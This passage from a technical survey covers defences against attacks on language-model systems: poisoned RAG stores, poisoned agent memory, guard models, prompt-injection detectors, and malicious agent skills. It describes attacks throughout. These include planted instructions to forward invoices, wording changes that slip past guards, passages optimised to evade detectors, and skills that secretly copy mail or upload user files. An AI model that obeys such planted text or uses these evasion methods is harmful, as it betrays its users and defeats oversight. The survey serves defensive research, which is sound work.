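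Spectral signatures are poorly suited to this filter. Web text has no labels to divide it into comparable groups. And if 250 of 260 million documents were poisoned, the method's guarantee would require the average representations of poisoned and clean documents to be about 2,500 standard deviations apart.

### Document stores

Before answering a question, many systems search a store of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who can place text in the store can make the system give a false answer without tampering with the model's training.

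Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Taught the Lie?* that a poisoned passage must both rank among the top matches for the question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. The passage therefore has to be close to the question in meaning, which makes it hard to distinguish from unpoisoned passages on the same subject. But attackers usually plant several passages for one question, and because these are all close to the question, they tend to be close to one another, which can make them easier to detect.

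*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this trace before anyone uses the store. Its detector links each document to the ten whose embeddings are most similar to its own. It keeps a link only if the similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average for all links, then flags every group of three or more documents that all link to each other. Without this threshold, the detector flagged over 99% of the harmless documents.

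Jin and colleagues compared CleanBase with PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which check each document separately for planted instructions. The figures are averages over six document stores. PoisonedRAG is an attack whose passages support a false answer and don't have to contain instructions.

| | CleanBase | PromptGuard | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.9% | 27.9% | 0.4% |
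| Recall, five attacks with general prompt injections | 98–100% | over 99% | 30–81% |
| Recall, PoisonedRAG without access to the search model | 94% | 64% | 2% |
| Recall, PoisonedRAG with access to the search model | 66% | 55% | 3% |

One of the stores held 2.68 million harmless documents and 500 poisoned ones added by the researchers. In the PoisonedRAG attack, CleanBase caught about 450 of the poisoned documents without access to the search model, but it also flagged some 48,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged were poisoned. Removing all the flagged documents barely affected the system's answers, since other documents contained the same information. Removal may do more harm in a company's archive, where monthly notices from one supplier could easily form a group of three near-identical documents, and no other document may record what each notice says.

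With a different embedding model, CleanBase missed 93% of the poisoned documents in the same store instead of 10%. An attacker can also avoid forming a group of three by planting only two passages for a question. Jin and colleagues argue that such evasion weakens the attack, but their experiment only partly supports this. When the attacker knew the whole system and optimised the passages to be unlike each other, CleanBase missed 96% of them, and the attack succeeded on 37% of questions, compared with 49% for the original attack on an undefended system. When another language model paraphrased the passages instead, CleanBase missed only 20%.

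### Agreement and tracing

Another approach is to wait for a question and check whether the retrieved passages agree. ReliabilityRAG generates an answer from each passage separately and compares the answers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, this took 163 seconds per question, compared with 8 for an ordinary search. Agreement is also misleading if the attacker controls most of the passages, and Zhang and colleagues note that a related defence, RobustRAG, fails once more than half are poisoned. In Jin and colleagues' undefended systems, poisoned documents usually made up about 90% or more of the search results, so an honest passage would have been the one that disagreed.

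Some falsehoods contradict nothing in the document store. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines five signals, including contradictions between documents and unusual embeddings, but its design cannot catch a changed value in an otherwise intact text, such as a different bank account number on an invoice. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for important words to which a language model assigns low probability in context, and reports removing over 90% of poisoned content. Like perplexity, this measure should work less well against fluent passages.

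Tracing begins after a user has reported a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' system, RAGOrigin, ranks the store by similarity to the question and has the model answer from successive groups of five passages. It stops once half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer, which typically leaves a few dozen candidates out of millions. Each candidate receives three scores:

- how close its embedding is to that of the question;
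- how well a language model can predict the question from the passage;
- how probable the wrong answer becomes when the model reads that passage alone.

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the candidates into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues report that it identifies poisoned candidates better than eight other methods across seven datasets and fifteen attacks. One of those methods, RAGForensics, comes from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). It asks a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages are poisoned and repeats the search until no poisoned ones remain among the top results, but it fails when the attacker disguises the link between passage and answer.

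RAGOrigin always sorts passages into two clusters, so it would flag some as poisoned even if the model had simply made a mistake. The operator must first establish that poisoning caused the error. Tracing also comes too late to help the user who received the false answer, though it can protect later users. *When Context Bites* (2026) aims to detect the attack while the model is writing, by checking whether the model's attention concentrates on a few documents instead of spreading over all the relevant ones.

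### The memory of agents

An agent's memory is a document store that the agent writes itself. It is smaller and more varied than an encyclopaedia, and an attack may need only one planted entry, so there may be no group of similar passages to find. The entry in the office example, a rule about copying invoices to a certain address, would look much like any other office rule.

Novelty is a weak signal of poisoning in an agent's memory because every useful memory is new when the agent stores it. The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that, without a defence, poisoned memories steered between 55% and 67% of their answers towards the attacker's goal. A filter for unusually novel entries left the rate at 43%. Memory sanitisation, the better of the two defences, reduced it to 27% overall, but only to 37% at the hardest of three levels.

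Detectors built for prompt injection also miss many poisoned memory entries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four such detectors. The one with the highest recall on attacks with strong signals caught 84% of them, but only 43% of attacks with weak signals. Retraining the detectors on poisoned memories did not meaningfully help. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that suggests content filters such as Llama Guard find nothing to flag because the planted entries contain plausible reasoning and are harmless in their context.

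Detection works better when it examines a document before the agent stores anything from it. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), classifiers that read a model's activations reached an AUC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents, though their precision would still depend on how rare attacks are. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes auditing entries already in memory after a bad action, by estimating how much each entry contributed to it and looking for entries that fit poorly with the rest. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes dedicated defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with little work so far.

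## Can a classifier recognise a harmful request by its meaning?

A fluent jailbreak can have the same perplexity as an ordinary message, but it still contains a request the model should refuse. Developers train guard models to detect such requests. A guard model is a language model that runs alongside the model it protects and labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

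According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, the model reads a prompt or an answer and writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds the code of the violated category. For a question about how to make a bomb, it writes "unsafe" and S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons.

A detector can turn the probabilities that the guard assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" into a score:

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

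Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" a probability of 0.6, so the score is one third. A guard that writes the more likely word would answer "safe", but a score of one third raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.25. An operator can therefore make the guard stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold, without retraining it.

The operator can also choose whether the guard filters inputs or outputs. An input filter stops a harmful request before the model responds. An output filter blocks the response only if it is harmful, since the model may handle a risky prompt safely. In Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but led to more refusals. As an output filter, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% at a false-positive rate of 11% in English, and 43% at 3% across seven other languages.

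The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives more detail on how the Qwen team at Alibaba trained its guard. The training data contained more than 1.19 million labelled examples, some written by people and some by language models. The team paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of similar form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as dangerous. Where examples had no labels, several Qwen models voted on them, and their verdicts matched a human-labelled sample with an F1 score above 0.9. The guard therefore learned much of its judgement from other language models, including some of their mistakes.

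### What the policy leaves out

Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. None covers attempts to override a model's instructions, for which Meta offers a separate detector. Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category, but it covers only explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning, which a role-play may not contain. The e-mail about the invoices could count as fraud or a breach of privacy under either policy, but the guard would need information showing that nobody authorised the transfer. Meta also warns that some categories, such as defamation and elections, require up-to-date facts that the guard may not have.

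Policies also differ on borderline cases. The Qwen team gave these a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team found such cases by training versions of Qwen3Guard on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and looking for inputs that the versions labelled differently. On a benchmark called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, but on OpenAI's moderation benchmark it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore mean only that the guard and the people who labelled the test followed different policies.

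*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on the same items from seven benchmarks. The guards raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their developers had documented.

Giving a guard a new policy helps only to some extent. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested guards on custom criteria, such as harm to a company's brand. On average, every guard did worse than a general model of similar size, and Google's ShieldGemma models were close to random guessing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested guards with a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of decomposition attacks with its own categories and 89% with the benchmark's, but the same change raised its recall on prompt injections only from 49% to 52%. Qwen3Guard caught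 69% of the decomposition attacks and 24% of the injections.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published a design in which the policy is also used to generate the training data. The design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that extract detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

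The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions for each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

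The system has two classifiers. One reads the user's input. The other reads only the answer and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this score passes a threshold, the answer stops. To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues gave every partial answer the label of the complete one, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

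λ × (next-token prediction loss) + Σ cross-entropy(y, p(harmful | first k tokens)), summed over k = 1 … T

The sum penalises the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimate and the final label, which trains it to recognise a harmful answer early. The first term keeps the classifier trained on ordinary language prediction, with λ setting its weight. As training went on, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far, because a stopped answer cannot resume. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer stops at the second token and the later drop makes no difference.

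The published results come from two versions of the system. People attacked the first, a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to take part and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the attacks. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Across all reports, the most successful participant obtained six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's own safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

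However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a real product. The participants got their best results by rewording questions until they seemed harmless, or by getting very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues attribute these results mainly to weak grading. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

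The second version used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a constitution for chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it on automatically assembled jailbreaks that used techniques kept out of the training data. The success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The added refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

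This version was practical to run, but it was not the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking. In the service with a million requests, 0.38% would mean about 3,800 extra refusals. If all of those requests were harmless, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be for real attacks, even if the system caught all 100. Anthropic has since replaced this design with Constitutional Classifiers++.

### Why meaning is harder to score than form

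A perplexity filter needs only the text, but whether a request is harmful can depend on facts outside it. A pharmacology student and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about how a nerve agent affects the body, and a classifier that reads only the question must give both the same score. The constitution therefore sorts requests by the kind of information requested, regardless of the person's purpose, so some students get a refusal and some attackers get an answer.

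Some answers also can't be understood without the question. If the user and the model agree to use everyday words for chemicals, the answer may look harmless to a classifier that reads only the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

Wording causes a more common problem, because a request can keep its meaning while losing the words that guards associate with harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, collected 647 harmful requests and produced an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. The open model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297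 of these, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful with respect to the original request.

Karne then tested four guards on the same requests. Comparisons of guards often fail to separate a guard's ability from its strictness. For example, *Exstill* (2026), which introduces a new guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless inputs, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 had the fewest false alarms, but its F1 score in English was 13 to 15 points below the new guard's. Karne avoided this problem by setting every guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts.

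| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Blunt wording | Indirect wording | Indirect wording, only requests that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

The last column matters most for safety, since catching a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents nothing. Every guard did worse there than on the indirect requests as a whole, which suggests that Gemma and the guards rely on similar cues. The AUC is a poor guide to how many requests a guard will miss. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.85 on the indirect requests but missed 60% of them at this threshold. All the requests were single messages in English, and Karne tested Llama Guard 3 rather than its successor, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

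Retraining can reduce the dependence on wording. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 harmful requests. The guard's recall on new indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had seen that style only in harmful examples. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three styles, that share fell to 1.1% and recall was 89%. The retrained guard still flagged 9% of a set of harmless questions containing words such as "kill", up from 0.4% before retraining.

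Training a guard on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to reduce such false alarms, can make it miss more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 of these prompts to the training data of a guard that had been trained on the harmful requests only in their original wording. Its recall on the indirect requests fell to 4%, apparently because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

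### Trained classifiers, judges and known attacks

A trained classifier generalises to requests that resemble its training examples in both wording and content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that every guardrail tested was substantially less accurate on new attacks than on public benchmarks. This may be because their training data included some of the benchmark prompts.

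A general language model can also act as a judge. It can apply knowledge learned outside safety examples, so it may recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar encoding or apply a policy it has never seen. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported that leading general models outperformed specialised detectors. Some specialised detectors flagged text structured like known jailbreaks but missed requests in simple encodings such as base64.

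*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to that benchmark, compared 33 systems from 17 developers and found more mixed results. The best guards and the best judges both caught 93% to 96% of plainly harmful content at similarly low false-positive rates, and the guards were about five times faster. This test excluded borderline cases. Judges did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. But they were slower, and the leading commercial models cost roughly 10 to 100 times as much to run.

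Each judge also needs its own threshold, because models differ in how readily they flag items. Given the same instructions in Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. All six general models were also overconfident, so an operator cannot treat a judge's stated confidence as the probability that its verdict is correct.

The simplest of the three methods measures how close a new prompt's embedding is to those of known attacks. Karne tested a version called Latent Guard, which takes the embedding from the protected model's activations and compares it with two averages:

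score = similarity to the average of 100 harmful prompts − similarity to the average of 100 harmless prompts

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, about as many as Qwen3Guard, which was trained on 1.19 million examples. The classifier caught 87% of the blunt requests, compared with 99% for Qwen3Guard.

A detector can also compare each prompt with individual stored attacks instead of an average. This should work well for copies and close paraphrases, and an operator can add a newly discovered attack without retraining. The detector has little basis for recognising an attack on a new subject or in an unfamiliar form. Harmless text about a known attack, such as a security team's report on it, may also lie close to the stored example and set off a false alarm.

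## How can a planted instruction be told from ordinary data?

The instruction to forward the invoices would be harmless if it came from the employee. A detector therefore has to judge where an instruction came from and whether it serves the user's request.

A detector can't identify a planted instruction from its source alone. The mail program can label a message as coming from outside the company, but honest outside messages also contain instructions, such as to return a signed form or pay by Friday. Their senders are addressing the employee, who decides how to respond. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a detector consider whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action.

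### Classifiers trained on planted instructions

The most direct approach is to train a small language model as a classifier, in the same way as a guard model, on texts with and without planted instructions. The trained classifier is fast, uses little compute, and needs no information about the user.

However, the classifier may learn the wording of its examples. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier for such attacks. It raised no false alarms but missed 59% of the attacks. A classifier they fine-tuned made no errors on the same dataset, but when they changed the content of the attacks and kept the structure of the tasks, it missed 85 out of 100.

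A classifier can also learn the wrong difference. If the attacked pages in the training data come from one kind of website and the harmless pages from another, it can score well by recognising the subject or the layout. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, avoid this by training on pairs. Each pair contains two copies of the same web page, one with a planted instruction and one without. For each pair, training minimises

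½ × (loss on the attacked page + loss on the clean page) + λ × softplus(m − (f(attacked) − f(clean)))

Here f is the classifier's score for a page, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows with z. The first part trains the classifier to label each individual page correctly. The second part penalizes it for scoring the two copies too similarly, where m is the desired gap and λ sets the penalty's weight. If m is 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a softplus of 0.85, and a gap of 3 gives only 0.08. The two copies share their buttons, menus and help texts, so the classifier can widen the gap only by reacting to the planted instruction.

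### A secret test task

Known-answer detection looks for the effect of a planted instruction instead of its wording. The detector gives a separate language model a small task with a known answer, adds the suspect text, and checks whether the model still completes the task. For the supplier's e-mail, the procedure could be:

1. The detector generates a random string, such as "T4KX9".
2. It tells the test model to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows.
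3. It adds the e-mail as that text.
4. If the reply contains the string, the e-mail passes. If the string is missing, the detector assumes that an instruction in the e-mail displaced the test task, and it raises an alarm.

This method needs no examples of attacks. An honest request to pay by Friday should not stop the test model from repeating the string. Unusual wording does not help an attacker if the test model still obeys the planted instruction instead of repeating the string.

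But the method works only if the planted instruction stops the test model from doing the test task. The test model may be less susceptible to the instruction than the office agent, or it may follow both instructions by repeating the string and then writing about the invoices. An instruction that depends on having a mail program may not affect the test model. In each case, the test model returns the string and the attack goes undetected. DataSentinel, a detector based on the same idea, fine-tunes the test model in a simulated contest between an attacker and a defender to make it more sensitive to planted instructions.

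Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The easy level repeats attacks from earlier benchmarks. The medium level adds newer techniques, such as emotional appeals and instructions wrapped in a data format. The hard level mixes legitimate and planted tasks in one prompt. Known-answer detection raised no false alarms at the medium level but missed every attack. DataSentinel made no errors at the easy level, but at the medium level it missed 55% of attacks and flagged 40% of harmless prompts. At the hard level it missed 28% of attacks and flagged every harmless prompt.

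### Comparing the tasks

An attacker can reword an injection endlessly, but it still has to give the model a task that the operator did not intend. PromptSleuth, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, uses a language model to compare tasks in four steps:

1. It reads the system prompt, in which the operator defines the agent's job, and summarises each task there in two to five words.
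2. It summarises the tasks in the user prompt, including any data in it, in the same way.
3. It labels each task from the user prompt as related or unrelated to the operator's tasks.
4. It flags the whole input if any task is unrelated.

Short summaries of instructions remove much of the disguise. The orders "retrieve access credential" and "send API token" (a token is a kind of password for software) share no words, but both fall outside an e-mail assistant's job.

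The office attack would probably pass, however. The operator's task is "e-mail management", and both tasks in the user prompt, "summarise messages" and "forward invoices", are related to it. Wang and colleagues give "send email" as an example of a task within such an assistant's job. To catch the attack, the detector would have to compare the e-mail with the employee's request instead of the operator's general description, since "forward invoices" is not part of "summarise messages". This comparison becomes less informative as the request becomes broader, because forwarding an invoice could be a proper part of "deal with this morning's messages".

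The best earlier defence in the benchmark was PromptArmor, which prompts a general language model to look for injections. It missed 3.7% of attacks at the easy level, 12% at medium and 35% at hard, where it also flagged 12% of harmless prompts. PromptSleuth's published scores cover the whole benchmark, so they can fairly be compared only with PromptArmor's overall scores. The table also includes AgentDojo, an older benchmark of simulated agent tasks by other researchers.

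| | Wang and colleagues' benchmark: harmless prompts flagged | Wang and colleagues' benchmark: attacks missed | AgentDojo: harmless prompts flagged | AgentDojo: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | 14.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| PromptArmor | 9.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DataSentinel | 5.0% | 66.7% | 0.01% | 48.8% |

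PromptSleuth's near-perfect result comes from a benchmark that its own developers designed around the same idea. On AgentDojo it still beats PromptArmor, but by a much smaller margin. In the service with a million requests and 100 attacks, a false-positive rate of 2.4% would produce about 24,000 false alarms alongside about 97 caught attacks. In the benchmark figures, DataSentinel's overall miss rate of 66.7% is higher than its rate at any of the three levels. An average of the three cannot be higher than all of them, so the overall scores and the scores by level must come from different samples or settings.

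The two versions of PromptSleuth differ mainly in how well the underlying model tells tasks from data. GPT-4.1-mini often treated a task-like passage in a document as a request, as a detector might with a supplier's "please return the signed form". GPT-5-mini rarely made this mistake, but it took 13.6 seconds per check on average, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. In a small test, asking GPT-4.1-mini to explain its verdicts made it miss 15% of attacks that it had otherwise caught.

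Some attacks add no new kind of task. AgentDojo includes cases where the user wants the cheapest hotel and the planted instruction is to book the most expensive one. Both are hotel bookings, so a summary of a few words can omit the difference. An e-mail that gives a false bank account for a payment the employee has already requested would cause the same difficulty.

### Attackers who know the defences

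Benchmarks of this kind use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can try again after a failure. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore ran a public contest, with prizes, to attack a simulated e-mail assistant. Each participant wrote an e-mail, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary of recent messages or for information on a subject. The participant won if the assistant retrieved the e-mail, the detector did not flag it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another e-mail in the mailbox.

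Participants knew how the defences worked in general and learned after each attempt which conditions they had met. They did not see the assistant's answer or its system prompt. The contest ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, with stronger defences in the second. In all, 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different texts.

Few attacks succeeded from start to finish, with fewer than 1% of first-round submissions meeting every condition. Evading the detectors also seems to have made attacks less effective. The assistant tried to send an e-mail after about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged, but after only 4% of those that no detector flagged. Part of this gap may arise because some participants sent harmless texts to probe the detectors.

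The organisers later ran the detectors on all the texts that had made the assistant send an e-mail. The text classifier was a commercial Microsoft product. TaskTracker compares a model's activations before and after the model reads the e-mails. The judge was a general language model instructed to look for injections.

| Share of attacks caught | First round (25,323 attacks) | Second round (3,688 attacks) |
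|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

None of the three flagged any of the organisers' synthetic harmless e-mails in this test. TaskTracker's result depends on which model's activations it uses. With the older Phi-3, it caught only 76.1% of the first-round attacks.

The contest produced the same ranking. Among teams that beat a detector in the first round, the average number of failed attempts was 89 for the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. These numbers varied greatly between teams and exclude teams that never succeeded. Even 506 attempts would be few for an automated attacker that received the same feedback. A real attacker usually gets less feedback, because a failed e-mail may produce no reply.

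One winning entry shows why the text classifier did worst. It reads like a hurried note from a colleague in trouble with the boss, who asks for a confirmation to be sent to a contact, mentions the "cool tool" he has seen, and promises pizza and beer as thanks. The note contains no order to ignore earlier instructions and no strange formatting. A classifier that flagged every such note would also flag much of a person's ordinary email.

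To measure false alarms on real correspondence, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 e-mails from Enron, the American energy company whose mail became public after its collapse. The text classifier, which had low recall, flagged none of them. Two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%. The Enron test used the contest's thresholds, which may differ from those behind the recall figures, so the false-alarm rates for the classifier and TaskTracker should not be combined with their recall figures. In an office that receives 1,000 e-mails a day, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would hold back about 50 honest ones.

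The contest covered only one kind of goal, sending an e-mail, and two fairly small models. But when the organisers replayed the attacks on GPT-5, which appeared after the contest, about 23% still worked.

### Web pages in different forms

Web pages contain even more legitimate instructions than e-mails do. A browser agent may receive a page as HTML source code, as Markdown (a simplified text version), as a screenshot, or as an accessibility tree, which is the outline of headings, buttons and links that browsers provide for screen readers.

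Chen and colleagues, at Perplexity and two American universities, compared detectors across these forms. Their benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of attacked and clean pages. In 32,187 pairs, the planted instruction comes from a real website that Perplexity's own browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the instruction unchanged and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy. They also checked that converting the page had not removed the instruction from any of the four forms, so missing text could not explain a detector's failure to find it.

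BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two small detectors, one for text and one for pictures, trained on such pairs. The other models in the table are general language models with a detection prompt. Each cell gives the F1 score out of 100, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

| | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) | 93.3 (6.1%) |
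| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 (45.9%) | 79.5 (33.3%) | 83.2 (26.4%) | 78.7 (28.1%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 (48.4%) | 71.8 (28.8%) | 78.4 (39.5%) | 37.5 (6.7%) |

The text form affects which attacks a detector catches, as well as how many. Of the attacks that the open model GPT-OSS 20B detected, it flagged 18.5% in only one of the three forms. It caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single form and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three counted. Checking several forms therefore raises recall, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Changing the form reduced recall most for subtle attacks. In Markdown, recall fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that assign the model a new role or set false preferences, but by only 4 points for overt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

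Among the general models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score in every text form, at just over 91, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. All these detectors received the page without the user's task, so they could not check whether an instruction fitted the task.

BrowseSafe-Guard did better at a small fraction of the cost, although it had the advantage of training on pages produced by the same process as the test pages. The researchers' method of collecting attacks also favours detectors in general. An existing language-model classifier or a search for suspicious phrases found most of the candidate pages. Three language models then voted twice on each page, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. A planted instruction that reads like an ordinary business request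 would often have failed this test, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the attacks that are hardest to detect.

A model can obey a planted instruction even if it flags the same page when asked to check for injections. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on the same pages twice, once with the detection prompt and once with an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during the task, the same model flagged the page in the detection test. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even if the same model does both.

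A separate detector still gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The researchers placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let a program revise each attack up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original instructions, but after the revisions, attacks succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. It helped more against an attacker with eight attempts, whose success rate fell from 78.9% to 60.4%. It also blocked 6.9% of clean pages, which lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%.

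### Instructions that users install themselves

An e-mail or a web page has no authority over an agent, so a detector can at least treat any command in it as suspicious. An agent skill is a package of plain-language instructions, often with small programs, that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. Skills are harder to judge because the agent is supposed to follow their instructions.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public directories in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. The directories later removed all 157.

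One of them closely matches the office example. It presents itself as an e-mail skill and tells the agent to send a blind copy of messages to an outside address, without asking the user's permission or mentioning it. Sending copies is a normal function of e-mail, so the evidence of bad intent is the demand for secrecy, which a detector can recognise without knowing the user's task. Another skill forbids the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions.

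Liu and colleagues found 632 separate weaknesses and harmful functions in 157 malicious skills. Of these, 84.2% were in the instruction files and only 8.5% in program code, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them. Many of the instruction files, however, simply contain a command to download and run a program. Only 16 of the skills relied mainly on overriding the agent's instructions, while 110 centred on running outside code, usually to steal passwords and other data. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from one template, so the percentages partly describe one campaign.

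The study confirmed at least 157 malicious skills, but the true number is probably higher. The researchers checked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would mean about 80 more among all the candidates. Malicious skills were still rare, at about one in 600, and pattern searches produced mostly false alarms. The best method that only scanned the files had a precision of at most 1.1%.

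Comparing a skill's description with its behaviour worked better. In 115 of the 157 skills, the researchers found functions that a user could not have inferred from the description. One skill for making presentations was a 98.3% identical copy of a legitimate one, with three added lines that told the agent to run a "backup" script. Backing up a file is a plausible part of the task, and the added lines don't reveal that the script uploads the user's files to a stranger's server.

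## What do the model's internal activations reveal?

A detector that reads only text has to work out what the text means. The protected model already does much of this work, and its activations contain the result. A simple statistical test on these activations combines statistical and semantic detection, because it measures departures from normal in numbers that encode meaning. Spectral signatures search a training set in this way, while the methods below evaluate a single input as the model processes it.

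### Distance from normal activations

One test records the activations of many normal inputs and measures how far a new input's activations lie from them. Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this, because some activations vary much more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, and μ is the mean of these lists over normal inputs. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives deviations more weight in directions where activations for normal inputs vary less.

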